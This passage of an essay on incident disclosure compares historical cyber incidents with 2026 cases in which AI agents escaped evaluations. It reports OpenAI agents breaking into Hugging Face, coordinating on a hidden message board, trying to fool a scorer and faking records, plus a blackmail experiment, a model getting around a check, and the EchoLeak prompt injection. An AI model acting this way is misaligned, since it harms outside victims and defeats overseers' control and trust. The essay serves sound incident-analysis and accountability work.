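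The experts understood the worm much better than the damage it did. Newspapers reported that it had infected about 6,000 computers. GAO found that somebody had taken an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected and applied that rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. GAO explained the weakness of the 6,000 figure in the body of its report, but the summary on its website lists "up to 6,000 computers" among the findings, which shows that outside reviewers can also give authority to a doubtful number.

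Cornell ran its own inquiry through a commission of six people, all from the university, including two computer science professors and a university lawyer. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission concluded Morris had acted alone and with "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. It suggested no specific changes to the computer science department's policies. That result was convenient for Cornell, though the later court case supported the main finding. The commission also criticised Morris's peers and mentors for giving him no clear guidance, and so found it "hard to fault him" for not reporting the flaws he discovered.

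*WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible* (Geymont, 1989) reports that the commission also dismissed an estimate of $96 million in damage as exaggerated and self-serving. The responsible side has an interest in a low figure when it runs the inquiry, but in this case the Harvard researcher's range supported one.

Cornell published its findings about five months after the worm's release. The provost had held the report back for six weeks because federal prosecutors and Morris's lawyer both asked him to. GAO's report came out in July 1989, more than eight months after the release.

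In both the worm and the July attack, an experiment got past the limits its author had set. The two differ in intent, since Morris meant to enter other people's computers. Investigators also had less evidence about Morris's reasons. He refused an interview on his lawyer's advice, so the commission had to speculate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*. It had one message in which a Harvard friend asked Morris for "any news on the brilliant project", but it couldn't reach the friend. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts in which the July agents set out their reasoning.

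Anyone with a copy of the worm could run it and see what it did, and experts in different cities could check one another's work. An AI model may act differently each time, so even with access to OpenAI's locked research model, investigators would have to run it many times to learn what it tends to do.

The Morris worm led the Defense Department's research agency to set up the CERT Coordination Center within weeks, so that people would know where to report the next emergency. GAO found that more than a month after the worm, several software makers had reportedly not supplied fixes for the flaws it had used. A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

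### The University of Minnesota's experiment on Linux

Linux is an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. Its maintainers, some of them volunteers, review every change that outsiders propose to its core, the kernel. In August 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send them changes containing deliberate flaws, which the researchers called "hypocrite commits". The researchers wanted to see whether the maintainers would notice the flaws, and did not ask for their consent.

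Other academics objected when the researchers publicised their paper that November, but the dispute became serious only in April 2021, when the same research group sent the maintainers a batch of poor-quality changes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, assumed this was another experiment. He banned the university from contributing and proposed removing its earlier work from the kernel.

His first account, that changes from the university's email addresses had turned out to be in "bad faith", was partly wrong. The next day the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board announced that the vast majority seemed to be in good faith (Corbet, 2021, *A statement on the UMN mess*). Kees Cook, who spoke for the board, later agreed in an exchange with the kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021) that the "bad faith" wording was "sub-optimal". The April batch came from an automated bug-finding tool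 that didn't work very well. People who have just learned that they were deceived may easily mistake an honest error for deception.

On 23 April the Linux Foundation demanded that the university provide the information needed to identify every flawed change from any such experiment, including the false names, email addresses and dates. It also demanded that the university make sure people normally consented to future experiments on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Kroah-Hartman told the researchers there was nothing more to discuss until they complied.

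The demand for a full list was reasonable because the maintainers couldn't produce one themselves. They could search for the university's email addresses, but the researchers had used other addresses for the changes that mattered most.

While waiting for the list, the maintainers rechecked 435 of the university's earlier changes and found 39 that still needed fixing. The advisory board's report, published on 5 May, thanked 85 developers for this work, according to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux.

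The university then checked the advisory board's work. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the researchers agreed with the findings but named an account that the board had missed. A visiting student had used it to send four changes, none of which the maintainers accepted. Cook (2021) thanked the researchers for pointing it out and for confirming that they had not experimented on any other software project, which only they could have confirmed.

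The researchers wrote that they had sent the hypocrite commits between 9 and 21 August 2020, but the advisory board's timeline, which Machek quoted, starts on 4 August. The two sides may only have counted a resubmitted change differently. Cook's reply doesn't mention this small discrepancy.

The University of Minnesota confirmed the findings 18 days after its first statement, according to the dated list it still keeps online. That is quick for a dispute that began with a ban. Each side had information the other lacked, and they corrected each other in public. The researchers withdrew their paper. The advisory board recommended that the university review its changes internally before sending them, and planned a guide for researchers who want to work with kernel developers.

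The AISI agent that invented supporters for its malicious code did something very similar to what the Minnesota researchers had done. The researchers had planned their deception and could be asked why, whereas nobody at AISI had planned the agent's. But AISI had records of what its agents had done, so it could list their actions without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. Such a list will have gaps if the records do, and OpenAI's records were incomplete.

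The proposed changes to Linux are still public, so anyone can review them again. An agent's decision to invent supporters is harder to study afterwards. It may depend on the exact prompt and what the agent had already tried, and another run could go differently.

### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email stored in Microsoft's cloud. They got into 503 personal accounts and accounts at 22 organisations. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge the digital tokens that Microsoft's servers accept as proof that a user has logged in.

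The State Department discovered the break-in on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. It could detect the break-in because it paid for Microsoft's premium logging and had written its own alert to search the logs. Few other victims, if any, had bought the same logs.

These details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of government officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. It interviewed 20 organisations and concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

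Microsoft first told the public on 11 July, 25 days after the State Department contacted it. On 6 September it published its explanation of how the hackers, whom it calls Storm-0558, had obtained the key, in a post titled "Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition". Microsoft wrote that one of its signing systems had crashed in April 2021 and that the file recording the crash had wrongly included the key. Staff had then moved the file to a less secure network, which the hackers could reach through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted it had no logs of the theft but called this "the most probable mechanism".

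Microsoft had never found a crash file containing the key. It realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate, and told the review board in November 2023. But it did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it. By then the board was finishing its review and had asked about a correction several times. Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". When the board asked in writing about its plans for the post, Microsoft replied that explaining them would reveal legally privileged advice.

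The board rejected the claim that the errors didn't matter. If a company knows how hackers got in, its customers can judge whether it has fixed the weakness. For six months, Microsoft's customers assessed their own risks in the belief that Microsoft knew how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft still did not know when the review ended.

The victims couldn't easily have found the mistake. The Commerce Department asked Microsoft for its logs and received only some of them. Microsoft turned on premium logging for the department after the break-in, but this recorded only later activity. The British government's cyber-security centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice led it to suspect that the hackers had stolen tokens from the devices. The security company Wiz found that the stolen key could give access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft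 had first indicated.

CISA, the American cyber-security agency, tried to reproduce the attack. It could imitate how the hackers had copied the email but could not forge a token, because it didn't have the key. METR and Redwood had a similar problem with OpenAI's locked research model. But a forged token works the same way every time, so one successful test would have settled how that step worked, whereas one run of an AI model would not be enough.

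Microsoft was partly a victim of outside attackers, and it had no record of their thinking or of how they had stolen the key. OpenAI was running the agents itself and had their written reasoning. A developer in OpenAI's position should therefore find it easier than Microsoft did to explain accurately what happened, although agents' records can be misleading.

Microsoft also had trouble reaching the people affected. It sent them emails, text messages and pop-up notices, which some people took for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email he got looked fraudulent. He changed his password without using the link, and learned from the FBI a month later that hackers had been in his account. The FBI eventually arranged for someone to contact every account owner it could identify. An AI developer would probably have the same problem, since a message from a stranger saying that an AI agent has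 used your password sounds much like a scam.

Microsoft's president told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the review. The company linked part of senior executives' pay to security, and it had already begun giving more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge.

### What became of the review board

The board had no power to compel evidence, so it relied on repeated requests and the pressure of a forthcoming report, which many of Microsoft's government customers would read, to get Microsoft's correction. Microsoft was willing to answer, and the same approach might have failed with a company that wasn't.

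In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. In a memo, the acting secretary described the decision as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board was partway through an investigation into Chinese hacking. The next month, a department official told senators that the department would bring the board back "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) considered the board vital but thought the administration could improve on its original design.

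The US Cyber Safety Review Board still had no members in November 2026, when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had outages within six days. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) noted that the institutions were largely investigating themselves. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) said their explanations might well be accurate but were also self-serving, and called for an independent body to check them.

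When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody in government had the job of writing this kind of review. Individual politicians sent questions instead. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 in September and said the company had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). He asked for answers by 1 October. A senator can attract more attention than an advisory board, but rarely has the time or technical staff to spend months checking a company's answers.

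### CrowdStrike's two reports

CrowdStrike sent out the update that led to Delta's lawsuit at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. The same day, CrowdStrike acknowledged that its update had caused the crashes and said there had been no cyberattack.

Five days after the outage, CrowdStrike said in a preliminary review that the update contained "problematic content data" and that a bug in its checking software had let it through. The company's full root cause analysis, published on 6 August, 18 days after the outage, explained the crash in more detail. The program on customers' computers expected 21 pieces of information from this type of update, but the code feeding it supplied only 20. The July update was the first to need the last piece, so the program tried to read memory it should not have touched,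 and Windows crashed.

The mismatch had existed since February. CrowdStrike's tests had missed it because they also never actually used the last piece of information. The root cause analysis showed that the file had exposed an older mistake in the program, and that CrowdStrike had been sending such updates to all customers at once instead of trying them on a few first. Someone who read only the preliminary review could reasonably have blamed one bad file. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages and let customers decide when to install them, and it hired two outside firms to examine its code.

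CrowdStrike is the best example of an organisation explaining its own failure quickly. Its preliminary review was incomplete, but the company labelled it as preliminary and replaced it within two weeks. However, CrowdStrike had little opportunity to mislead anyone, because its customers had the faulty file and millions of crashed computers, and independent researchers began publishing their own analyses of the crash on the first day.

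The crash was also easy to reproduce, because a computer with the same software and file would fail in the same way. OpenAI, by contrast, had to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done over several days, and why. It would be unfair to expect a developer to explain within 18 days why its model acted as it did. But it should need no longer than CrowdStrike took to say when its staff first noticed something wrong, because that is in their messages and incident records.

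CrowdStrike's analysis explains the code much better than it explains management. It identifies the lack of a staged release as a problem but gives little information about who decided to do without one, or why. OpenAI's August report has a similar weakness. Delta's lawsuit may reveal more about CrowdStrike's decisions.

### Uber's concealed breach

In 2016 two hackers used stolen passwords to get into the private code of Uber, the ride-hailing company. They found a key to Uber's cloud storage there and used it to download data about 57 million riders and drivers, including around 600,000 drivers' licence numbers. On 14 November they emailed Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and demanded money.

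The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber when Sullivan learned of the new one. He had testified to the agency under oath about Uber's security ten days earlier, but he did not tell it about the new breach. According to the evidence at his trial, he arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had not taken any data.

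Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017. When he asked about the incident, Sullivan gave him a summary that left out the data theft. The new management learned the truth with the help of outside lawyers, dismissed Sullivan and told the public on 21 November 2017, 372 days after the hackers' email.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means actively concealing a serious crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. Uber had already paid $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The secrecy may have harmed other companies too, since prosecutors said the hackers went on to attack other technology firms after Uber failed to report them.

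The case has less to do with AI agents than the other cases do, but it shows what can happen when the person responsible for security controls what the chief executive, the regulator and the public hear. Nothing in the 2026 record suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic did anything comparable, and both disclosed incidents that the victims had not traced to them.

The criminal law might also apply differently. Misprision requires that somebody has committed a federal felony. Uber's hackers had, and both later pleaded guilty. If an agent breaks into a company and no human intended it, there may be no felony for the developer's staff to conceal. Obstruction would be easier to prove because it depends on what people hide from an official inquiry. The FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an employee who hid an intrusion from the agency could be charged with obstruction even if the intrusion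 was not a crime.

Prosecutors had to use emails, documents and colleagues' testimony to piece together what Sullivan knew. Agent traces could help investigators establish what an AI developer's employees knew. If the developer kept the traces and logs of who opened them, the traces would show what its agents did and the logs might show which employees had opened the traces.

### What the cases support

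| Case | First public account from the responsible side | Delay | What it got wrong or left out | What led to a fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Cornell's report, April 1989 | 5 months after release | Why Morris did it | His trial |
| Minnesota | Researchers' paper, November 2020 | 3 months after the first changes | Which changes were deliberately flawed | The maintainers' ban and demands |
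| Microsoft | Post of 11 July 2023 | 25 days after the State Department's warning | How the hackers got the key, which Microsoft then explained wrongly in September | The review board's questions |
| CrowdStrike | Statement of 19 July 2024 | Same day | Why the update crashed computers | CrowdStrike's own analysis |
| Uber | Statement of 21 November 2017 | 372 days after the hackers' email | Little about the breach, which Uber had hidden until then | New management, then the criminal trial |

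These cases give little evidence that organisations must choose between speed and accuracy. CrowdStrike produced a rough but broadly right explanation in five days, while Microsoft took 82 days to explain the stolen key and got it wrong. Microsoft's main mistake was to present a theory as the result of a finished investigation. An early account does little harm if it separates what investigators have found from what they suspect.

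Organisations seem to correct themselves faster when other people can check what they say. CrowdStrike's customers could examine the crash themselves, and the Linux maintainers could inspect every change they knew about. Microsoft's customers lacked the evidence to challenge its theory, and Uber's did not know a breach had occurred. OpenAI took 36 days to disclose all its early warnings, much less than Microsoft's 188-day delay, though METR, Redwood and several reporters were asking questions for most of that time. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into were closer to the position of Microsoft's customers.

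Outside review helped most when the reviewers could keep asking questions, but it did not always produce the answer. The Cyber Safety Review Board never learned how the hackers had stolen Microsoft's key, and the Linux advisory board needed the Minnesota researchers to tell it about the missing account. Outsiders also made mistakes, such as the figure of 6,000 infected computers and Kroah-Hartman's accusation of bad faith. These are good reasons to let the responsible organisation comment on an outside report before publication, so long as it cannot decide the report's contents.

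Five cases are far too few to show how often organisations give false accounts. All five are American, two involve universities, and none involves an AI agent. They are also famous, partly because the first accounts proved wrong or the damage was impossible to hide. An organisation that fixed a small problem and described it honestly would have attracted little attention. The public also wouldn't have heard of Uber's breach if Sullivan had kept it secret.

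## What an adequate public account should contain

People read an account of an intrusion for different reasons. An affected party wants to know which passwords to change. Security teams at other organisations want to recognise the same attack in their own logs. Researchers want to know why the agent broke in, and the public wants to know whether the developer was careless.

Hugging Face wrote its notice of 16 July mostly for affected parties, and it served them well. The company told users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts, and gave an address for reports. The notice was less useful to defenders. In it, Hugging Face wrote that a malicious dataset had run code on its servers in two ways, but in its timeline of 27 July it described one of the two as a way of reading the server's files. Elastic, which sells security software, used the timeline to match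 each stage of the attack with a rule for detecting it. Elastic was promoting its own product, but its guide would have been very hard to write from the notice alone.

A public account that serves one group of readers can harm another. Defenders would like the name of every service the agents used, but some of those services may prefer to stay anonymous. Victims need an immediate warning, which leaves no time for the experiments researchers need. For example, Anthropic's own reruns later overturned the explanation of its models' motives that it gave in July. The public wants to know who left OpenAI's evaluation running, but staff who expect blame will tell investigators less.

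A long account of what the agents did can also distract readers from the people involved. Wijk and colleagues wrote 91 pages on the July attack, but OpenAI's terms excluded all management decisions from their account.

Most of these conflicts are about timing or audience. A developer can send passwords and account names privately to their owners, publish the basic facts within days, and wait to explain the motive until someone has tested the explanation.

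### Causes, and the records that reveal them

A developer can't say what caused an intrusion unless it kept the right records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records those are. They borrowed from accident investigation the idea that an incident has a chain of causes, and sorted the causes into three classes:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the methods used to train it, its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets for every task) and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
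- Contextual factors come from the situation: the task, the tools available and the information the agent found.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly. The authors use the term to describe behaviour and don't assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

The July attack had causes in every class. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents already had an unauthorised message board and a route to the internet, so the model could learn to use both. Many runs shared one Artifactory login by design, and many tasks were impossible. The agents misunderstood how the scorer worked. They also recognised that Hugging Face was off limits and chose to attack it anyway.

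The framework has no obvious place for the on-call staff who advised against stopping the evaluation in June. This is odd because the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influence. A public account needs a fourth class of cause for decisions that people made while the agents were running.

Ezell and colleagues also separated what a developer should publish from what it should keep for investigators:

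| Record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Every input and output, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and version, harmless settings | Training methods and data, a log of changes, secure access to the model |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version and abilities | Every attempted action, its result, and how the agent got access |

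One example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what could happen. But outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and followed them anyway, which they would need to know to judge the fix.

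OpenAI's records fell short of this standard. Its transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and the company told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent checked the clock. They tested this method against the exact times of 20 actions, which OpenAI retrieved for them.

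How long a developer keeps its logs also matters. Anthropic found its January intrusion about seven months later. If it had kept evaluation logs for only 30 days, which Ezell and colleagues say is its default for customers' data, the logs of the intrusion would already have been deleted. They suggest keeping logs for longer when incidents are more likely or could be more severe, and hacking evaluations clearly qualify.

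### Telling intent from accident

Even complete records may not show whether an agent meant to do wrong. Researchers have started to call this problem model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls an action misaligned if the AI system knew it went against what the user intended, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising.

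The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In 86% of runs of one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. A reader told only about the blackmail would have blamed the model for something the prompt had strongly encouraged.

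Investigators start with the chain of thought, which suggests possible motives. They then work out what each motive predicts, change one thing and run the model again. The post's example is Kimi K2 Thinking, which was given a simple coding job but couldn't submit it because the existing code was full of errors and failed a check. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as the investigators expected if it was avoiding work. They also expected it to steer reviewers away from its work if it knew that the developer would object, but it didn't do so when given the chance. The investigators concluded that the model was lazy, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that their test for a cover-up could have missed one.

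The July agents look worse by this standard. Wijk and colleagues found none that thought the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found at most six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did. One agent asked on the message board for permission to email a dataset's owner, and another refused because that would be social engineering, meaning tricking a person into giving access. So at least some agents could recognise a limit and keep to it during a break-in.

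The agents' motives are less certain. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. It labelled scorer information as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for solutions therefore had some support but was incomplete.

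Reruns would help settle this, but OpenAI has locked away the research model. Hugging Face has also repaired the servers, so nobody can repeat the attack under the original conditions. The Alignment Forum post suggests having a language model imitate outside services in such cases. It also advises developers to save the files an agent was working with, as well as the transcript. Until someone has done reruns, a developer should publish what its agents wrote about their reasons and label it as the agents' own statements.

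### What to publish in the first days

An adequate account has eleven items, which can't all be ready at once. The developer can publish four of them in the first stage, the week after it learns that its agent was responsible.

A public account should cover the affected parties first, because they may still be in danger. The developer should say how many there are, what kind of organisations they are and what they should do, and should name those that agree to be named. It should also state the limits of what it has checked. Customers need to know what an agent could have changed as well as what it did change. Dubach points out that an intruder may have been able to alter a package even if an investigation finds that no tampered package was released. The July agents, for example, edited a private Hugging Face repository without affecting any release.

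The first account should give the exact name and version of each model and list the safeguards that were off, because other organisations may be running the same model. These details would have prevented the confusion in July about whether OpenAI had been testing a forthcoming product.

The developer should also publish the agent's exact instructions, which it already has and can release without analysing anything first. Without them, readers can't tell whether the agent disobeyed or did roughly what somebody had asked.

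A public account should explain from the start why material was redacted. Wijk and colleagues offer a good model. Their first page sums up the effect of OpenAI's cuts. They also marked individual cuts where they occurred and put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets. This takes a developer very little effort and shows readers where to be cautious.

### What to add in the first weeks

The developer should be able to publish a full timeline within about a month. Hugging Face published one for its own systems in two weeks. For each important event, the timeline should give the times when it happened, when a monitor recorded it and when a person understood it. Readers can then tell whether the developer needs better monitoring, because events were recorded late, or better management, because people took too long to understand what had been recorded.

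The timeline should also give the source of its entries. Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier reproduced, does this well. The company recovered the agents' actions from logs on a machine they had used, sorted them into about 6,280 clusters and checked them against its own logs.

At this stage, the developer should also disclose missed warnings and the decisions that followed them. It should explain what the responders knew, what choices they had and why they chose as they did. It can identify people by role, since the public needs to know, for example, that an on-call engineer lacked the authority to stop a test, but not the engineer's name.

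By then the developer can also quote the agents' reasoning. The quotations need to come from the same mix of agents as a redacted sample of transcripts would, and the developer should state what share of the agents behaved in each way. If agents gave one another orders, the account should include those orders. Wijk and colleagues thought the July agents may have treated assignments from the message board as instructions.

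A search for similar past incidents shows whether the intrusion was isolated or part of a pattern. The developer should report how many runs it searched and what method it used. Anthropic reported the number, so when it later found the January intrusion, readers could see that even a large search had not been enough.

Every version of the account after the first should list any corrections. Each correction should include the date, the old claim, the new claim and the reason for the change.

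### What to leave for the final report

Root causes take longest to establish, and three months is a reasonable limit for explaining them publicly. The developer has to examine both security and training, because a model that looks for ways out of its sandbox would keep looking after the sandbox was improved, and even a better-behaved model might escape a bad sandbox by accident.

OpenAI's August report shows what a study of training can add. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this came from training models to work together through an official tool. If that's right, other developers that train agents to collaborate should look for the same pattern.

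Finally, the account should list the fixes and give a way to check them. OpenAI had already fixed Artifactory once before the attack. After engineers rebuilt it, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, so the repair seemed to work. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and about three hours later an agent was on the internet. A developer should therefore have outsiders attack the repaired system with agents at least as capable as the ones that escaped, and publish how long it withstood them.

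### How five accounts compare

The table checks five documents against the list. Three concern the attack on Hugging Face: OpenAI's August report, Hugging Face's technical timeline, and the investigation by METR and Redwood. The others are Anthropic's post of 30 July and AISI's incident report. Hugging Face, as a victim, could not have supplied several of the items, and OpenAI had excluded others from METR and Redwood's investigation.

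| Item | OpenAI | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Partly: two of four outside accounts described | Yes, for its own customers | Mainly Hugging Face | Partly: counted but not named | Partly: actions listed, targets not named |
| Models and safeguards | Yes | No access | Yes for models; safeguards not assessed | Mostly | Models and number of actions |
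| Exact instructions | No | No access | Summary only | Partly | Faults described |
| Redactions with reasons | No statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Names withheld |
| Timeline with detection gaps | Yes, with one large hole | Attack in great detail | Attack only | Main dates | Yes |
| Missed warnings and decisions | Warnings, but few reasons | No access to OpenAI's | Out of scope | Partly: mix-up with Irregular | Yes |
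| Agent reasoning | Excerpts in a separate post | Inferred from commands | Yes | One transcript | Partly |
| Similar past incidents | Partly | May activity missing | Out of scope | Yes, but missed one | 10 of 122 runs in one challenge |
| Corrections | No list | Yes | Yes | In a later report | None known |
| Root cause | Security and training | Its own flaws | Test design only | Test set-up | Test set-up and prompts |
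| Fixes with a way to check | Many fixes, few checks | Its own fixes | Out of scope | Fixes promised | Clean-up with GitHub |

OpenAI's report is the most complete on causes, and AISI's is the most direct about a bad decision. Readers of all three documents on the Hugging Face attack would still not know what instructions the agents had or why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue in June.

### What OpenAI left out

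The prompt is the most important omission and the easiest to fix. Forlini explained that ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a company can use as they are or alter. Only OpenAI knows whether it changed them, so outsiders can't determine the actual prompt from the templates.

OpenAI's own results suggest that the prompt could matter a great deal. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the light, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. The Codex set-up could cut the rate of break-ins by more than 99%. OpenAI presented this as reassurance about its products, but it also means the choice of set-up may have been one of the main causes of the attack.

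The result is hard to interpret. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the effect of each is unknown. It didn't name the model it tested, and it had stopped running the research model on 25 July. Elsewhere in the report, it attributed a drop of the same size to ChatGPT's set-up. Publishing the prompts would clear up much of this.

OpenAI's table of key events also has no entry between 21:06 on 11 July and 06:29 on 12 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. If the cause was a routine crash, Hugging Face was lucky. If a person or an automatic control at OpenAI ended those runs, someone might have had reason to look at them a week before the 19 July alert.

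The report contains no list of corrections, so readers have to compare OpenAI's four accounts to see what changed. It also conflicts with the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues, published on the same day. OpenAI wrote that the agents "successfully completed its [the collective's] objectives", but Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer, which was their main goal. OpenAI also counted 14 working Hugging Face credentials in the 10 July discovery, while Wijk and colleagues counted two. The difference in credential counts is minor, but the disagreement about objectives affects how capable the agents seem. OpenAI had seen drafts of the other report and could have addressed both.

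The report covers earlier activity connected with Artifactory and Hugging Face, but not the rest of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI later acknowledged to California. Readers in August could not have known that the attack was one of so many.

### Where the rival views disagree

Supporters of every view could accept that an account should cover the affected parties, the models, a timeline and the fixes. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published some version of these, but Meta did not. Few would openly oppose including corrections or reasons for redactions either. The disputes are about the other items.

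Advocates of full release would say that quotations chosen by the developer are not enough, while developers worry that competitors could use the records to imitate their models. An outside researcher could test whether a proposed selection is enough by writing down conclusions from it and then reading the full records to see whether those conclusions hold. The July investigation came close to such a test. The first 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The researchers learned a lot from them, but needed the larger set that OpenAI provided later to discover that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records. This is good evidence for including a random sample. A developer that still fears imitation could train a small model on the proposed excerpts and see whether it improves.

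Missed warnings and decisions are harder to disclose, because a frank account can become evidence in court. Supporters of self-investigation think a developer will be honest enough anyway, while supporters of outside investigation want someone else to interview the staff. California's lawsuit may produce OpenAI's internal messages from June and July. If they match the August report, developers' own accounts deserve more trust, but if they reveal warnings the report left out, the case for outside interviews would be strong.

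METR wants investigators to search the training data, but developers also regard their training methods as trade secrets. OpenAI could test its own theory by training two small models, one with the official collaboration tool and one without, and counting how often each improvises a message board. An outside reviewer could watch the experiment and confirm the result without publishing the method.

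Supporters of mandatory reporting want a complete count of similar incidents. Developers can fairly reply that a "loss of control" may be trivial. An outsider could examine a random sample of OpenAI's 80 or more cases and report how many reached somebody else's system. If nearly all stayed inside OpenAI, a yearly total would probably be enough for the public, but if many reached other systems, each of those needs at least a short entry of its own.

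People who want developers to compensate affected parties would add a twelfth item, the amount offered. A developer's lawyers would probably object that an offer looks like an admission of fault, and some recipients would want privacy. Publishing only the total and the number of recipients would meet most of these objections. It would also show whether anyone besides the largest victim had received anything.
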